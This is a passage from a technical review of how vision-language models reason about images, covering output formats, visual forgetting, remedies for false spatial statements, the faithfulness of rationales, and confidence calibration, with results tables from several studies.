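explanation:  free text
relation:     "in front of" or "behind"
```

The explanation and the relation come too late to help. If the cup is level with the laptop or missing from the picture, constrained decoding would also force the model to write something false. This version avoids both problems:

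```
observations: free text, one or two sentences
relation:     "in front of", "behind", "same depth" or "not visible"
verdict:      "Yes", "No" or "cannot tell"
```

These names keep their order even if software sorts them. The schema is also short, which seems to matter more than using JSON.

Asking for observations before the answer improves accuracy only if the observations are useful. A small open model that often writes down the wrong relation might well be more accurate if it answers first, though nobody seems to have tested this on images. However, the text after the answer wouldn't show how the model reached it.

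### How much of this applies to images

The experiments above all used text tasks. Few studies have directly measured the effect of a required format on image tasks, and the clearest measurement comes from *Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026). In one example, a poster shows "50% OFF" next to a price of $50. If someone wants to change the discount to 30%, the model should notice that the price has to change too. Across 461 such cases, four models found 4.2 points more of the necessary changes in free text than in JSON on the same task. GPT-4o lost 8.7 points with JSON, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 1.0. Markdown did about as well as free text, with 58.8% against 58.4%.

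A language model scored the replies, so exactly how much the required format hurts performance is uncertain. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited a set of JSON replies with 52.7% of the changes, while DeepSeek-V4-flash credited the same replies with only 41.6%, although it gave higher scores than Claude on free text. The task also involves finding everything that matters in a picture, which is quite different from making one judgement about a cup.

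Evidence from other image studies is only suggestive. Zhang compared free text with fields, but the form also asked for bounding boxes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format. Removing JSON from Mitra and colleagues' scene-graph prompt lowered accuracy slightly, but this was tested on only one older model. According to *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), Iwanowski and Gahbler found that forcing a structure on a model that was locating objects could make it invent objects to fit the structure.

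Models can usually produce valid JSON, but getting the values right is much harder. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), small models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision produced valid JSON about 95% to 100% of the time when extracting data from documents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best score for correct values was 67.2% on images, compared with 83.0% on text.

Vision-language models write token by token, as text models do, so the effects of field order and of a missing allowed value should carry over. How much a required format lowers accuracy on image questions is conjecture. The loss may be small for the cup question, which involves little reasoning for a format to disrupt, and the classification results of Tam and colleagues suggest the same. For chart and geometry questions, where much of the reasoning happens in text, the loss is more likely to resemble that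 on mathematics. A second pass can recover reasoning that the format disrupted, but if the free text wrongly says that the cup is in front, the formatting pass will copy the mistake.

### Choosing how to get a readable answer

Free text followed by a formatting pass is the safest choice when a question needs steps and the model is small and open, or when the form is long. The second prompt might read:

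> Below is a written answer to a question about an image. Copy its judgements into the form. Do not add or correct anything. If the text does not state a value, write "not stated".

Leaving the image out of this call makes the model less likely to form a new judgement instead of copying the old one. The extra call makes the wait longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens in total.

When the reasoning field comes first, the model can reason and answer in a single call. A format with two or three fields should reduce a recent closed model's accuracy little, if at all, and it is worth trying on an open model before adding a second pass. The token limit should be generous, and it helps to read a few raw replies to check that the fields arrive in the intended order.

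When a model does best answering a question directly, the required format needs only the answer. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a test with charts and visual tables, requires a JSON object with the single field "answer", which should contain "UNANSWERABLE" if the image doesn't support an answer. Plain text may also be enough. In *VMMU* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about images, software could read a valid option from 99% of the closed models' replies and 95% of the open models'. Llama-4-Maverick was the exception at 77%, and it makes sense to restrict a model like that to the listed options.

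## Getting the model to check the image again

When a small open model has written that the cup is in front of the laptop, its answer usually follows that sentence, even if the photograph shows the cup behind it. Showing the model the photograph again should help if the model became less able to use the image as its text grew longer. It should change little if the model could use the image all along but relied on the written sentence instead.

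### The case for visual forgetting

The first explanation is called visual forgetting. Much of the evidence for it concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, added up the weights on the image tokens while Vision-R1, an open reasoning-trained model, worked through a randomly chosen mathematics problem. The image's share of attention fell to almost nothing by the end, though their plot shows only that one problem.

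They also interrupted three reasoning-trained models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that require careful looking, it finished more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 attributed 55% of Vision-R1's wrong answers to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Stopping Vision-R1 60% of the way through its reasoning gave the right answer to 8.8% of the questions it eventually got wrong, though a few of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

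These results fit forgetting, but a false sentence late in the reasoning could mislead the model and produce much the same pattern. Another test by Tian and colleagues separates the two explanations better. GPT-5 wrote true and false claims about each image without seeing the question, such as "The bus sits on a black flatbed trailer". The researchers inserted these claims at various points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning and asked the model whether they were correct. The later the claim appeared, the worse the model did, until it was close to guessing. Its own reasoning contained little about these claims, so a false sentence there can't easily explain the decline. An unrelated claim in the middle of a derivation might confuse a model for other reasons, but this test is the best evidence that the model loses information about the image as it reasons.

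### Replaying the image, and training against forgetting

Tian and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the model unchanged. In visual replay, they inserted a smaller copy of the image at four roughly evenly spaced points in the reasoning. They also tried inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" or "I have to look back" into the model's own text at similar points. Attention to the image jumped after each insertion. VLAA-Thinker's average over ten benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 52.3% with the sentences and to 53.2% with replay. Vision-R1's rose from 53.4% to 54.0% with the sentences.

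Their third remedy, VAPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that uses the true and false claims during training. At 20 random points in each response, the model has to judge a claim about the image. The reward for the response is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1 · R_claims

where R_claims is the weighted share of claims the model judged correctly. A claim at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because the decline is worst there. The last term applies only when the final answer is right, which stops the model from collecting it with trivially short reasoning.

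Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 46.3% on the ten benchmarks before training, 51.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, and 55.9% with the claims. The claims added 4.4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, about three times what replay added to VLAA-Thinker. Replaying the image to the trained model brought no further gain.

A model can evidently attend more to an image without answering questions about it much better. When the researchers rewarded the model simply for giving the image tokens more weight, its average over six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training and 56.0% with the claims.

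### Why a second look did little for spatial questions

Zhang ran a similar test on 2,850 spatial questions, with much less encouraging results. Zhang had six open models write their rationales, then showed each model the image again and asked for the option letter. Accuracy rose by 0 to 0.8 points. Five of the six had lost 3.5 to 9.2 points by writing steps, so nearly all of the loss remained. Repeating the question along with the image recovered at most 1.5 points.

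Zhang also replaced the rationale with neutral text of the same length. When this filler was in its own completed turn, all eight models compared stayed within 2.3 points of their direct accuracy. Putting a few hundred tokens between the image and the answer barely reduced accuracy, as long as the text wasn't about the image.

The token counts give only weak support for reconciling the two studies by treating forgetting as a problem of long reasoning and false statements as a problem of short reasoning. The rationales in Tian and colleagues' study averaged 201 to 341 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, and Zhang allowed up to 512. The one reasoning-trained model in Zhang's filler test wrote 307 tokens on average, and filler of that length left its accuracy unchanged. Zhang didn't try re-showing the image to that model, so ordinary and reasoning-trained models could still differ.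 Neither study covers reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, where forgetting may well be worse.

The timing of the second look seems a more promising explanation. Tian and colleagues replayed the image while the model was still reasoning, so it could affect later statements. Zhang showed it after the rationale was complete, when the relation was already in the text and the model only had to choose a letter. The questions differ too. A geometry problem or a chart may require several readings, while "Is the cup behind the laptop?" requires one. Neither study tested timing directly by inserting the image before the relation in some rationales and after it in others, with the same models and questions.

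The two results are also closer than the diagnoses suggest. Replay added at most about 1.5 points on average, and Zhang's second look added up to 0.8. The two cases differ in how much there was to recover.

### When the model still needs the image

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when a model loses access to the image. The experiments blocked attention to the image tokens from a chosen layer or token onward, but kept everything the model had already computed. The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

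When the model answered directly, blocking the image after it had read the question didn't hurt performance, so it had already taken in what it needed. When it reasoned in steps, it still needed the image while writing. On drawn scenes with six or seven objects to count, blocking the image after 32 tokens hurt performance about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token. Blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. On counting questions about photographs, the effect had already faded by token 32.

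The content of the model's text mattered more than its length. In one task, the model first identifies which quarter of a picture contains the only red triangle, then counts the blue objects there. The first answer, "lower right", is correct but contains none of the colours needed for the count. When Osaka and colleagues blocked the image just before the model wrote the first of these colours, accuracy fell by 16.7 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they waited until the text contained enough information to determine the count.

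They then replaced the model's stored representation of the picture with that of a similar picture containing a different number of blue objects. This pulled answers toward the new number if it was done before the colours were in the text, but had no visible effect if it was done afterwards.

This makes the fall in attention seem less worrying. A model that has correctly noted the colours can count them without looking at the picture again. But when the note is wrong, as the "front" field often was in Zhang's test, a model that relies on it won't catch the mistake. This also suggests that a reminder to look at the image has to come before the model writes down the relevant fact.

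The before-and-after comparison comes from one model and simple drawings. The model may also have settled on an answer by the later point, so the experiment doesn't prove that writing the colours made the image unnecessary. With the same 64 tokens of text in place, blocking the image lowered performance by 6 points if the model had been able to attend to it while reading the question, and by 14 if it hadn't. The model evidently keeps some visual information that never appears in its text.

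### Remedies that need no correct answers

If a second look comes too late, another approach could be to prevent the false statement or keep it from determining the answer. Zhang tested several such methods on small open models. None of them requires knowing the correct answer, so they could be used on new images. The table shows the change in points compared with direct answers. "New questions" are questions that were not used to develop the method.

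| Remedy | First test questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the sentence that flips the answer | −6.4 to +0.6 | not tested |
| Read the answer off the last written relation | +4.0, +3.9 and −13.0 on three sets | −5.4 |
| Ask the model to perceive first, in its own turn | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| Ask the model to perceive first, in the user's turn | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| Answer directly when confident, otherwise use steps | +1.1 to +2.5 in four of seven models | −0.8 to +2.1 |

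**Resampling** is the most elaborate method. The software records the model's direct answer and checks that answer's probability after every sentence of the rationale. If a sentence pushes the probability below 50%, the model rewrites it up to four times, stopping when a version no longer does so. If all four fail, the software drops the sentence. In the six cases where step-by-step reasoning had significantly hurt performance, resampling scored 9.8 to 21.8 points higher than ordinary steps.

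The method never significantly beat direct answering, and it could hardly have done so, because it is designed to defend the direct answer. It also discarded 59% to 96% of the cases in which step-by-step reasoning had corrected a mistake. A user would use 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens and get roughly the same performance as direct answering, but would also have a rationale that agrees with the answer.

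**Reading off the relation** addresses a different failure, in which the model correctly writes which shape is in front but then answers the question wrongly. Two other language models extract the last relation from the rationale, and a program uses it to work out the answer. On 1,600 questions about drawn shapes, where neither size nor height indicates depth, this beat direct answers by 4.0 points on average, and the two InternVL models gained 10.0 and 8.1. On photographs, the method scored 0.1 points above ordinary steps and 5.4 below direct answers. The models seldom drew the wrong conclusion from a true relation there, so it had little to correct. The method can't help when the relation itself is false, which explains the loss of 13 points on Synthetic Depth.

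Perception-first prompts, the remedy most users would think of, did worse than direct answers on both kinds of question. The model sometimes wrote nothing when the prompt was placed in its own turn. Placing the prompt in the user's turn led to false claims about which shape overlapped the other, since asking a weak model for a more careful description gives it another chance to write something false. Molmo-7B-D lost 27.2 points with this placement.

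**Answering directly when confident** uses the gap between the two options' probabilities, much like the selective splitting that Khan and colleagues tried with sub-questions. It came closest to being useful, but the threshold that worked on the first questions didn't transfer reliably, and no model's change on the 767 new questions was distinguishable from zero.

Zhang also asked each question twice, with the options in opposite order, and averaged the probabilities. This improved direct answers for three of seven models on new questions. The method doesn't involve rationales and probably works by cancelling a preference for one letter. The JSON form described earlier also had mixed results, because its "front" field was often wrong.

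### Training the model to look before it answers

These methods didn't make the models consult the image at the last step, so Zhang ran a pilot that tried to train one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, to do so. The pilot used 5,040 examples built from newly drawn scenes. Each contained an image and a rationale the model had written earlier, with the conclusion removed. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and rewarded only the final letter. The image always determined which letter was correct.

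There were two versions. The matched version paired each rationale with the image it described, and 13.3% of the examples contradicted the correct answer, only because the model made a mistake. The counterfactual version paired each rationale with two opposite images, so the image contradicted the text in half the examples.

Zhang measured the result by keeping the original model's rationale fixed and swapping the image for its opposite. An effect of 100 points means the answer follows the image, and 0 means the image makes no difference. The composite photographs show two real objects pasted onto a background, and the second image reverses the order in which they were pasted.

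| Measure | Before | Matched | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, composite photographs (points) | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect, mirrored photographs (points) | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Direct accuracy, 4,015 questions on natural images (%) | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Direct accuracy, 767 new questions (%) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Steps minus direct, main set (points) | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
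| Previously correct answers kept (%) | 98.9 | 96.2 | 92.8 |

The transfer from drawings to photographs is impressive, because the effect on the same composites was only 40.7 points when the untrained model answered directly. The mirrored photographs are a slightly easier test, because the questions about left and right were worded the same way for the training drawings.

There are also smaller drawbacks. The last row covers new questions that the untrained model had answered correctly both directly and with steps. With its rationale held fixed, the counterfactual version got 7.2% of them wrong, compared with 1.1% before training. A test with blank grey images suggests why. The matched version still followed the written relation on 83.7% of the composites, which is sensible when the text is the only evidence. The counterfactual version did so on only 65.6%, so it had partly learned to discount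 text in general. Training on ordinary mistakes seems to teach the model to check the image well enough without adding deliberate contradictions.

The training removed the penalty for writing steps, but it gave steps no advantage over a direct answer. At least in this one model, then, training can change the tendency to follow the text.

### Help from outside on medical images

The boxes and descriptions that Wu and colleagues supplied with medical images are another way to improve what a model writes. Their separate effects show which kind of help each model lacked. These are the gains with steps on SLAKE, in points, for three of the four models:

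| Model | Box only | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B (general) | +6.97 | +11.31 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | +6.98 | +2.74 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | +9.05 | +8.58 |

The general model gained more from the description, perhaps because it could detect a shadow but not name it. Lingshu, which already had the vocabulary, gained more from being told where to look. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on three models. When all four models had the description but no box, step-by-step answers still scored below direct answers with the same description.

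A hospital may already have some of this information, and Wu and colleagues suggest using existing reports and radiologists' notes. The remedy then depends on those records being right. All the help in this experiment came from outside the models, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can produce such help itself.

### What a prompt can and can't do

The surest way to get a model to check the image again by prompting alone is to start a new conversation with the same image and question, without the earlier reasoning. This amounts to asking for a direct answer. On Zhang's composite photographs, reversing the image moved direct answers by an average of 20.5 points across seven models, but by only 3.0 when the models' own rationale was included. If the new answer differs, the image is worth checking by eye.

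Telling a small open model to "look again" in the same conversation is unlikely to correct a relation it has already stated. Attaching the image again is more worthwhile in a long calculation that needs several readings from a chart or figure. Doing so before the next reading will probably gain a point or two. The image should also stay available for follow-up questions, because a correct earlier answer may not contain the details needed for the next question.

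Resampling sentences and answering by confidence require access to the model's probabilities, which usually means running an open model. Training requires that too, along with images whose correct answers are known. For many users, switching models is easier. When Zhang kept the rationale fixed and replaced difficult drawings of overlapping shapes with their opposites, the effect was 74 to 92 points for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, but 1 to 4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Zhang had queried the last three with reasoning turned off, so turning it on is worth trying before switching models, although no one has shown that this is enough.

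Even a model that notices a changed image may not correct its own mistake about an unchanged one. Claude Opus 5.5 misdescribed 17 of the 150 difficult drawings. When it saw each of those drawings again with its false description still in the conversation, it gave the wrong answer for at least 9 of them.

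## Judging whether the intermediate statements can be trusted

Some users need the fields as much as the answer, but a field that is good enough for one use can be useless for another. A program that records where objects are in thousands of photographs needs the spatial relations to be true. A person deciding whether to believe an answer reads the rationale to find out where the answer came from.

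### True, consistent or faithful

A written relation is true if it matches the image. It is consistent with the answer if the answer follows from it, and faithful if it reports what actually drove the answer. For "Is the cup behind the laptop?", each property can hold without the other two:

| Only this holds | Real position of the cup | Field | Answer | What drove the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
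| Truth | behind | "behind" | No | a habit of answering No to questions about depth |
| Consistency | in front | "behind" | Yes | an expectation that cups stand behind laptops |
| Faithfulness | behind | "in front of" | Yes | the field, which the model applied the wrong way round |

The model gives the right answer only in the bottom row, where two mistakes cancel.

Checking whether a statement is true requires looking at the image. Checking consistency requires only the text, so a program can confirm that "behind" comes with "Yes" and every other position with "No". Testing faithfulness requires changing the field or the image and seeing how the answer responds, because the output alone doesn't reveal it. Zhang did this by keeping the rationale fixed and reversing the image, which moved the answers of small open models very little.

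Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, explicitly use it to mean consistency. Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, use it for reasoning that an image's annotations support, which is closer to truth. A model with a high score in either study may still have reached its answers in a way that its stated reasoning doesn't describe.

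### Right answers with weak support

SpatialChain takes its questions from GQA, a collection of photographs with human-annotated scene graphs. One question asks about kittens to the right of some bread, which is to the right of a knife, although the animals there are birds. Nine models wrote reasoning and an answer for 899 such questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the reasoning with the scene graph, without seeing the image, and scored it from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the reasoning contradicts the evidence or invents things, and 0.5 means it is mostly grounded but some step has weak or missing support.

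Sousa and colleagues count a correct answer as a shortcut if its reasoning scores 0.5 or less. The last three columns give the share of correct answers whose reasoning scores at or below a cutoff. "Tuned" marks models that the researchers trained on similar questions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Score ≤ 0.5 (%) | Score ≤ 0.4 (%) | Score ≤ 0.5, second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 85.0 | 22.2 | 2.9 | 46.6 |
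| Qwen3-VL-4B, tuned | 82.2 | 19.4 | 2.0 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 47.3 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 | 26.4 | 1.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 79.9 | 39.0 | 0.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 72.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 37.3 |

Fewer right answers rest on false statements than the shortcut rates of 19% to 58% suggest. For seven of the nine models, nearly all the shortcuts disappear when the cutoff drops to 0.4, so their reasoning was more often thin than wrong. The two InternVL models are the exception, and for almost 30% of the smaller one's correct answers, the judge found the reasoning clearly unsupported.

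Thin reasoning often just repeats the question. Asked whether there was a teddy bear to the right of some bears hanging from the ceiling, one model wrote that there was, in almost the same words, and answered yes. The judge scored this reasoning 0.5, and human annotators scored it 0.30 on average. Such a statement is true whenever the answer is right, but it gives the reader nothing extra to check. The "relation" field in the cup question has the same weakness, since "behind" and "Yes" express a single judgement. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better supported. InternVL3.5-8B wrote reasoning about seven times as long as the reference and still had a shortcut rate of 47%.

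The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.6, the second judge, was much stricter but ranked the models in a similar order. Human annotators also scored 198 of the responses, with two people scoring each one. The rank correlation was 0.44 between two people's scores and 0.49 between the judge's and one person's. The judge therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but that agreement is only moderate. The test also covers little about depth, since "in front of" or "behind" is the first relation in only 18 of the questions.

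### Answers that contradict their own reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested five reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions. They put a false caption before the question, or began the reasoning with a false statement and let the model continue. Both lowered accuracy substantially, and adding a few words of doubt, such as "but I think", recovered part of the loss. A language model then checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Three judges all agreed on 89% to 94% of the responses, depending on the benchmark, so consistency seems much easier to judge than whether the image supports the reasoning.

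When the reasoning began with a false statement, many of the correct answers followed an argument for the wrong option. The models that lost the least accuracy contradicted their own reasoning the most, even on ordinary questions with no false text. This inconsistency can help, because a model that ignores a false statement can still answer correctly, but its rationale would mislead anyone who read it as an explanation.

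The closed models o3, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers couldn't write the start of a closed model's reasoning and could only tell it in the prompt to begin with the false statement. Consistent reasoning can still be false. In one case, a closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" so that the picture fit a misleading caption.

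Reinforcement learning may cause some of the inconsistency in open models. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy rose, but its reasoning became less consistent with its answers. Their reward depended only on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning supported that answer. Adding consistency to the reward restored consistency. However, when they combined this reward with training on misleading captions and reasoning, the training became unstable and did little to make the model more resistant to false text.

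### Training against false steps

Rewarding consistency doesn't make the statements true. In *SceneAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train for truth more directly, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote a scene graph for each image and question, and the model wrote a rationale from the image and the graph. The model then wrote more rationales without the image, from versions of the graph that the researchers had damaged. Training raised the probability of the rationale from the intact graph relative to those from the damaged graphs.

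They damaged the graphs in four ways. For the desk photograph, this would mean reversing a relation so that the laptop is behind the cup, replacing the cup with the lamp, deleting the cup, or adding an irrelevant detail such as a window in the background. The added detail comes from the same scene and can be true, so the training discourages irrelevant statements as well as false ones.

Accuracy on HallusionBench rose by 5.6 to 24.0 points. Training on good rationales alone produced much of that gain, since copies of the models trained that way scored only 2.5 to 7.5 points lower. On GQA, the change was between −0.4 and +0.6 points. All the GQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions, so the largest gain was probably three more correct answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning became more faithful, but they scored only the answers in their results tables,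 and better answers are weak evidence that the intermediate steps are more often true.

Sousa and colleagues did score the steps. They trained the two tuned Qwen3-VL models on 28,350 pieces of reasoning that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from scene graphs. For the 4B model, shortcuts fell from 26.4% to 19.4% of correct answers, but the share with a score of 0.4 or less rose from 1.0% to 2.0%. The 8B model showed the same pattern. The models may have learned to spell out more relations without making fewer false claims, although these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The tuned 4B model also got worse on another spatial benchmark, mainly on questions about which object is close or far.

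### Confidence after reasoning

Checking every field by hand is slow, so it would help if the model's confidence showed which answers to check. But Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that the probability a model assigns to its answer becomes a much worse guide once the model has written its reasoning.

Suppose a user discards the least confident answers first. With a good measure of confidence, the error rate among the remaining answers falls quickly. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares this improvement with the best possible one:

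PRR = improvement over discarding at random ÷ improvement with a perfect ranking

A PRR of 1 means every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, and 0 means the measure is no better than chance. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with steps. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | PRR, answer probability | PRR, agreement |
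|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| Outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

The answer probability became less useful even where steps improved the answers. The reasoning-trained version of the same model answered 80.3% of the mathematics questions correctly, but its answer probability was practically useless, with a PRR of 0.011.

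The rationale is an input to the answer, so once it contains "The cup is behind the laptop", "Yes" is almost certain wherever the cup is. That answer's probability then mainly measures how well it fits the rationale. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without steps. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its reasoning converged on 3.

Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the rationale mentioned the answer. They replaced every mention with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The evidence is less clear for mathematics questions, where hiding random tokens worsened the ranking, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation.

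Agreement between repeated answers is the best substitute they found, and it works with closed models because it doesn't require probabilities. It takes ten runs instead of one, and asking for steps made it less useful for pet breeds. It also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always takes the lower object to be the nearer one, ten runs may agree on the same wrong relation. Even with steps, agreement differed from the true accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points in mathematics and 33.6 on the expert questions. It is better for deciding which answers to check first than for estimating how many are right.

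Asking the model whether it is confident takes less compute but had mixed results. When the model reasoned step by step, the PRR of its reply about confidence rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on mathematics but fell from 0.709 to 0.314 on pet breeds.

### Doubt without abstention

A rationale may express doubt even when the final answer sounds certain. Jin and colleagues used mosaics to cover the part of an image that a question depended on. Reasoning-trained models then wrote more often that they might have misread the picture or made a wrong assumption, but they still seldom declined to answer. The closed model o3 did better in one example, where it zoomed in on the covered area, concluded that the detail was missing and declined to answer.

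Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to their spatial questions. The five open models chose it 0.6% to 8.1% of the time on average with ordinary prompts, and 0.3% to 9.9% with a misleading caption. The false caption evidently did little to make the models cautious, although abstaining wasn't the ideal response because the image still contained the answer.

Phrases such as "Let me double-check the image" are therefore an easy way to pick out items for a person to review. Their absence is only weak evidence that an output is correct, and neither study measured how well these phrases predict errors.

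### Auditing the fields

A user can learn more about a particular form by checking a sample of its outputs:

1. Draw about 200 items at random from the images the model will actually process, and make sure that enough of them have the answer "No". In SpatialChain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 88% of the questions whose answer was yes and 67% of those whose answer was no.
2. Have someone label each field from the image before seeing the model's output. The labels should use the field's own allowed values, plus "can't tell". A person who has already read "behind" is more likely to see the cup there.
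3. Have a second person label some of the same items. If the two often disagree about a value, its definition is probably too vague.
4. Compare the labels with the model's fields and note the kind of error, such as a reversed relation, a wrong object or a missing one.
5. Count how often the field and the answer are right or wrong together.

This table uses invented numbers for 200 questions like the one about the cup:

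| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation right | 132 | 8 |
| Relation wrong | 24 | 36 |

The model answered 156 questions correctly (78%) but got only 140 relations right (70%). The 70% figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to store the relations.

In the 8 cases at the top right, the model wrote the correct relation but drew the wrong conclusion. A program that works out the answer from the field would correct these. Before using one, the user should check the 24 right answers with a wrong relation, which make up 15% of all right answers. Some of these wrong relations still lead to the right answer. For example, if the cup is level with the laptop and the field contains "in front of", the answer is still "No". If this explains 6 of the 24 and the other 18 answers contradict their fields, the program would correct 8 answers but make 18 right answers wrong, lowering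 accuracy to 73%.

The 36 cases where both are wrong suggest that the model has trouble detecting the relation, so a larger image or a closer crop is worth trying. Even the 132 cases where both are right don't show that the relation led to the answer.

With an open model, the user can test whether the answer depends on a field by taking the same items, changing the field from "behind" to "in front of", deleting the answer and letting the model write it again. If the answer stays "Yes", the field doesn't explain it, and the model based it on something else, perhaps the image. If the answer changes to "No", the field influences it but may still be an incomplete explanation, because the model could have settled on "Yes" early and written "behind" to match.

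## Giving the direct-answer prompt a fair test

Suppose step-by-step prompting scores three points higher than direct answering on 500 photographs of desks. The gain may come from the written steps, or it may come from clearer wording in the prompt, replies that are easier to score, or more computation. A statistical test can't separate these causes, because adding photographs doesn't remove bias from the comparison.

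### Wording

Awal and colleagues compared prompts for questions about images in a study first released in 2023. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) did so on a broader scale, testing 61 prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. The simplest prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Others added spelling mistakes, put the question in JSON, promised a $100 tip or told the model to act as a careless student. Some of these changes shifted a model's accuracy by up to 15%.

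Ordinary rewording affects accuracy less than deliberately asking the model to answer like a careless student. Within a category of similar prompts, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was typically about 0.8 points, though it was larger in every category for the two closed models. Variation of this size matters when the effect of step-by-step prompting is only two or three points.

The table compares the simplest prompt with a typical one. "Typical" is the average over all prompts after dropping the best and worst tenth.

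| Model | MMStar, simplest / typical (%) | MMMU-Pro, simplest / typical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 / 43.6 | 36.6 / 33.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0 / 55.6 | 45.8 / 44.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 / 67.2 | 59.3 / 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 / 55.5 | 53.5 / 57.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 57.0 |

The simplest prompt was a strong baseline for the open models and a weak one for GPT-4o. Part of GPT-4o's gap may come from reasoning. Many prompts had two versions, one for open and one for closed models. One version required only that the last line contain the answer, which left room to write steps first, while the other allowed only the letter. Even "Think step by step before answering" had a letter-only version, and a model that followed it wrote no visible steps. Counting the tokens before each answer is the simplest way to check whether a prompt produced written steps or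 a direct answer.

Trying more wordings of one prompt than of the other can also create a false gain. Suppose ten wordings of the step-by-step prompt are equally good, and their measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their average. If a researcher compares that score with the score of a single direct wording, the step-by-step prompt will look about 1.5 points better on average, even if the two prompts are equally good.

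A researcher can compare the prompts more fairly by writing the same number of wordings for each, perhaps four, and revising them on images left out of the final test. The researcher then reports each prompt's average score as well as its best. For the cup, the direct wordings could include "Reply with one word, Yes or No", "Answer Yes or No only" and a version with lettered options. Every wording should also contain the same information. If only the step-by-step prompt includes a definition of "behind" as farther from the camera, or a suggestion to check which object hides the other, some of its gain may come from that hint.

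### Prompts from outside a model's training

A reasoning-trained model can fail under a direct-answer prompt for reasons unrelated to the image. Most of the eight such models that Kancheti and colleagues tested did slightly better without step-by-step reasoning, but GThinker fell 23 points, from 62.52% with its own reasoning prompt to 39.38% without it, because it failed to follow the format. On many questions, it produced a tool-call marker and then line breaks until it ran out of tokens.

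Including one such model in an average can reverse the conclusion. Across all eight models, accuracy averaged 59.6% with steps and 57.5% without, so steps seem to help by about two points. Excluding GThinker, the averages are 59.2% with steps and 60.0% without, so steps seem to lower accuracy slightly.

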